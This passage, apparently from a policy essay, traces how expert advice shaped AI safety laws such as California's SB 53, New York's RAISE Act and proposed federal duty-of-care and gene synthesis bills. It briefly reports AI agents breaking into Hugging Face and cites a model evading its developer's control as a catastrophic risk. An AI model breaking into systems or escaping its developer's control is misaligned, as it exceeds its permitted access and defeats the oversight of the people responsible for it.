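| Companies disclose their safety practices | Publish a safety plan, with sensitive parts removed | Large developers publish a plan for catastrophic risks, and developers publish a report with each new frontier model |
| Outsiders test models, and the law protects researchers who do so in good faith | Annual independent audits | No audits and no such protection; large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
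| Whistleblowers have legal protection | Yes | Yes |
| The state collects reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| The rules do not depend on computing power alone and can adapt | Computing power and training cost | Computing power, with the heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million, and yearly advice on updating the definitions |

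The legislature had to add a definition of catastrophe. SB 53 covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Covered causes include expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and a model evading its developer's control. Legislators also added fines of up to $1 million and a requirement that companies regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

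The law differs most from the expert advice in its treatment of independent testing. Wiener's July version would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. A company can therefore publish a thorough plan to keep its AI from helping with weapons, and nobody outside the company has to check whether the plan works.

The working group did not invent whistleblower protection or incident reports, since both ideas predate it. It can much more plausibly be credited with the shift from making companies responsible for preventing harm to making them disclose what they are doing about it. The legislature credited the group in the bill's opening findings, and Newsom did so when he signed the bill.

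The other explanation is that, after the veto, Wiener needed a bill Newsom would sign, and a report from experts Newsom had chosen was the best available guide to that. The industry also had less to fear from SB 53, since Anthropic endorsed it and several developers already published similar safety plans. These explanations describe how the report influenced the bill more than they cast doubt on that influence. Advice that indicates what the governor will accept is likely to influence a legislator even if the legislator has heard all of it before.

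#### New York and Illinois

Assembly member Alex Bores, who has also sponsored a gene synthesis bill, and state senator Andrew Gounardes got New York's RAISE Act through the legislature in June 2025, days before California's final report came out. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after the sponsors agreed to drop the ban and base much of the act on California's SB 53. California's experts therefore influenced New York mainly through that statute. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is stricter than California's.

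The similarity between Illinois's SB 315 and the California report is not enough to show that the report influenced the bill, because Illinois legislators can borrow from other states' laws without reading the studies behind them. Showing expert influence would require a draft or a sponsor's statement that connects a particular provision with the report or with a witness in Illinois.

### Advice that stalled

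Studies of expert influence mostly examine laws that passed, which makes experts seem more powerful than they are. Some failed proposals follow expert advice more closely than SB 53 does.

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for extreme AI risks that covered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power would have to know their customers and report big purchases. Developers of the most powerful models would have to secure them and obtain a licence before release. Alstott had recommended very similar measures to Romney's subcommittee seven months earlier. Romney had said at that hearing he wanted one agency in charge, and the framework proposed several ways to arrange that.

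The framework matches one witness's testimony more closely than anything in S. 3741 does, though several of its ideas were common in Washington by then and the senators could have got them elsewhere. They turned it into a bill in December 2024. The bill lapsed within weeks, when that Congress ended, and Romney retired from the Senate.

Proposals merely to study the problem have also struggled. In July 2023 Markey and Budd introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act, which would have had the health department assess whether AI could help someone develop a dangerous pathogen, but the bill went no further. In the current Congress, S. 4363 would add the risks of engineering biology to the government's next biodefence assessment. The Congressional Research Service also lists S. 3952, which includes work on safeguards against AI-assisted chemical and biological threats.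 The rapid report Inglesby requested in 2023 was close to the smallest step Congress could take, and it is a bad sign for harder measures that even bills like these have stalled.

#### The duty of care

In September 2026 Senators Ted Cruz, Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, were negotiating a much stronger measure. According to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which reprints a Reuters report, it would let the Secretary of Commerce demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. The senators were also considering a role for federal courts if the government wanted to block an unsafe model.

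Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". The definition matters for biological misuse because a company might satisfy a loose standard by training its model to refuse obvious questions about weapons, while a strict standard could require it to run a controlled trial with novices before release.

SB 1047 had already contained a duty of care. The "Rogue AI" hearing took place two weeks after Reuters described the talks, so the idea did not come from there. Reuters relied on an unnamed Senate aide and lobbyists, so outsiders cannot yet compare a draft with any testimony. By early December the senators had not agreed on a bill.

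### Why some advice gets through

Lobbying is the usual explanation for failed AI laws, but it explains only some of the failures. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, and disclosure rules passed the next year after a duty of care had failed. Lobbying cannot explain why Congress has yet to pass a gene synthesis law, because large DNA companies and the heads of the main AI companies agree with the experts that one is needed.

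Party control does not explain any better why screening bills have not passed. They failed when Democrats held the Senate and Republicans held the House, and they were still pending after almost two years of Republican control of both. Their sponsors come from both parties. Mehta and Hopkins blame general gridlock and disputes between committees, which fits the facts better. A bill that hardly anyone opposes can still fail if no party leader thinks it is urgent.

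President Trump's opposition matters more for legislation on AI models than for legislation on DNA screening. He said in September 2026 that existing powers were adequate to deal with technology companies, which suggests that he would not sign a bill imposing a duty of care. But his 2025 order sought to extend DNA screening beyond federally funded research. Proposals can also fail without a hostile president, as the Romney framework did when it stalled under Biden, whose administration was already acting on AI.

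Another obstacle is federal preemption, in which a national law stops states from enforcing their own. AI companies want one set of rules, while many supporters of SB 53 fear that a weak federal law would replace it. The negotiators discussed blocking some state laws as part of the duty of care. Screening causes less conflict, and Gammack would prefer a national rule to a mix of state laws that includes California's proposed screening law, AB 1864.

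Incidents probably best explain when Congress pays attention. The duty-of-care talks became public two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Both events concerned loss of control. A law written in response to them may do little about biological misuse, even though most of the expert testimony on misuse came earlier and was more specific.

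### The next Congress

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), published on 4 December, the leading proposals include:

- federal safety standards for AI systems;
- continuous independent evaluation of frontier models;
- compulsory incident reports;
- transparency rules for high-risk models;
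- a "kill switch" that would let some companies stop their systems after a breach.

Members have not agreed which of these to include in a final bill, or whether the bill should override state laws. They also have not decided whether to create a Senate committee for AI, which might reduce the disputes over jurisdiction.

Independent evaluation, which California's legislators dropped from SB 53, would be the most useful of these against misuse, provided that the evaluators test what people can do with a model as well as whether it behaves as intended.

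Public opinion helps supporters of regulation. In a September poll reported by the Associated Press, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Nat Purser, whose institute wants mandatory audits, said she was more optimistic than a year earlier, partly because states had begun to pass laws. But Democrats will not have the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so they must persuade Trump or choose measures he already accepts.

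Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that lawmakers align their proposals with the White House's legislative framework of March 2026. He listed several of its aims, including protecting children, holding down electricity costs and preventing censorship. None of those he listed concerns weapons, so following his suggestion could make a deal easier but leave out the danger that witnesses had described for three years.

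A gene synthesis screening law has better prospects than a general AI law. The president has approved the principle, NIST is due to write the technical standards, and legislation has sponsors from both parties. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 and pass the result early in 2027. Its proposal would cover suppliers' foreign and American customers and have NIST test screening software against sequences designed by AI.

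The new federal policy could help or hurt this effort. Suppliers that build a verified system for their federally funded customers may as well use it for all customers, which would lower the cost of a mandate and give them more reason to want one imposed on their rivals. But members could also decide that the executive branch has dealt with the problem, and let suppliers choose whether to use the system for privately funded customers.
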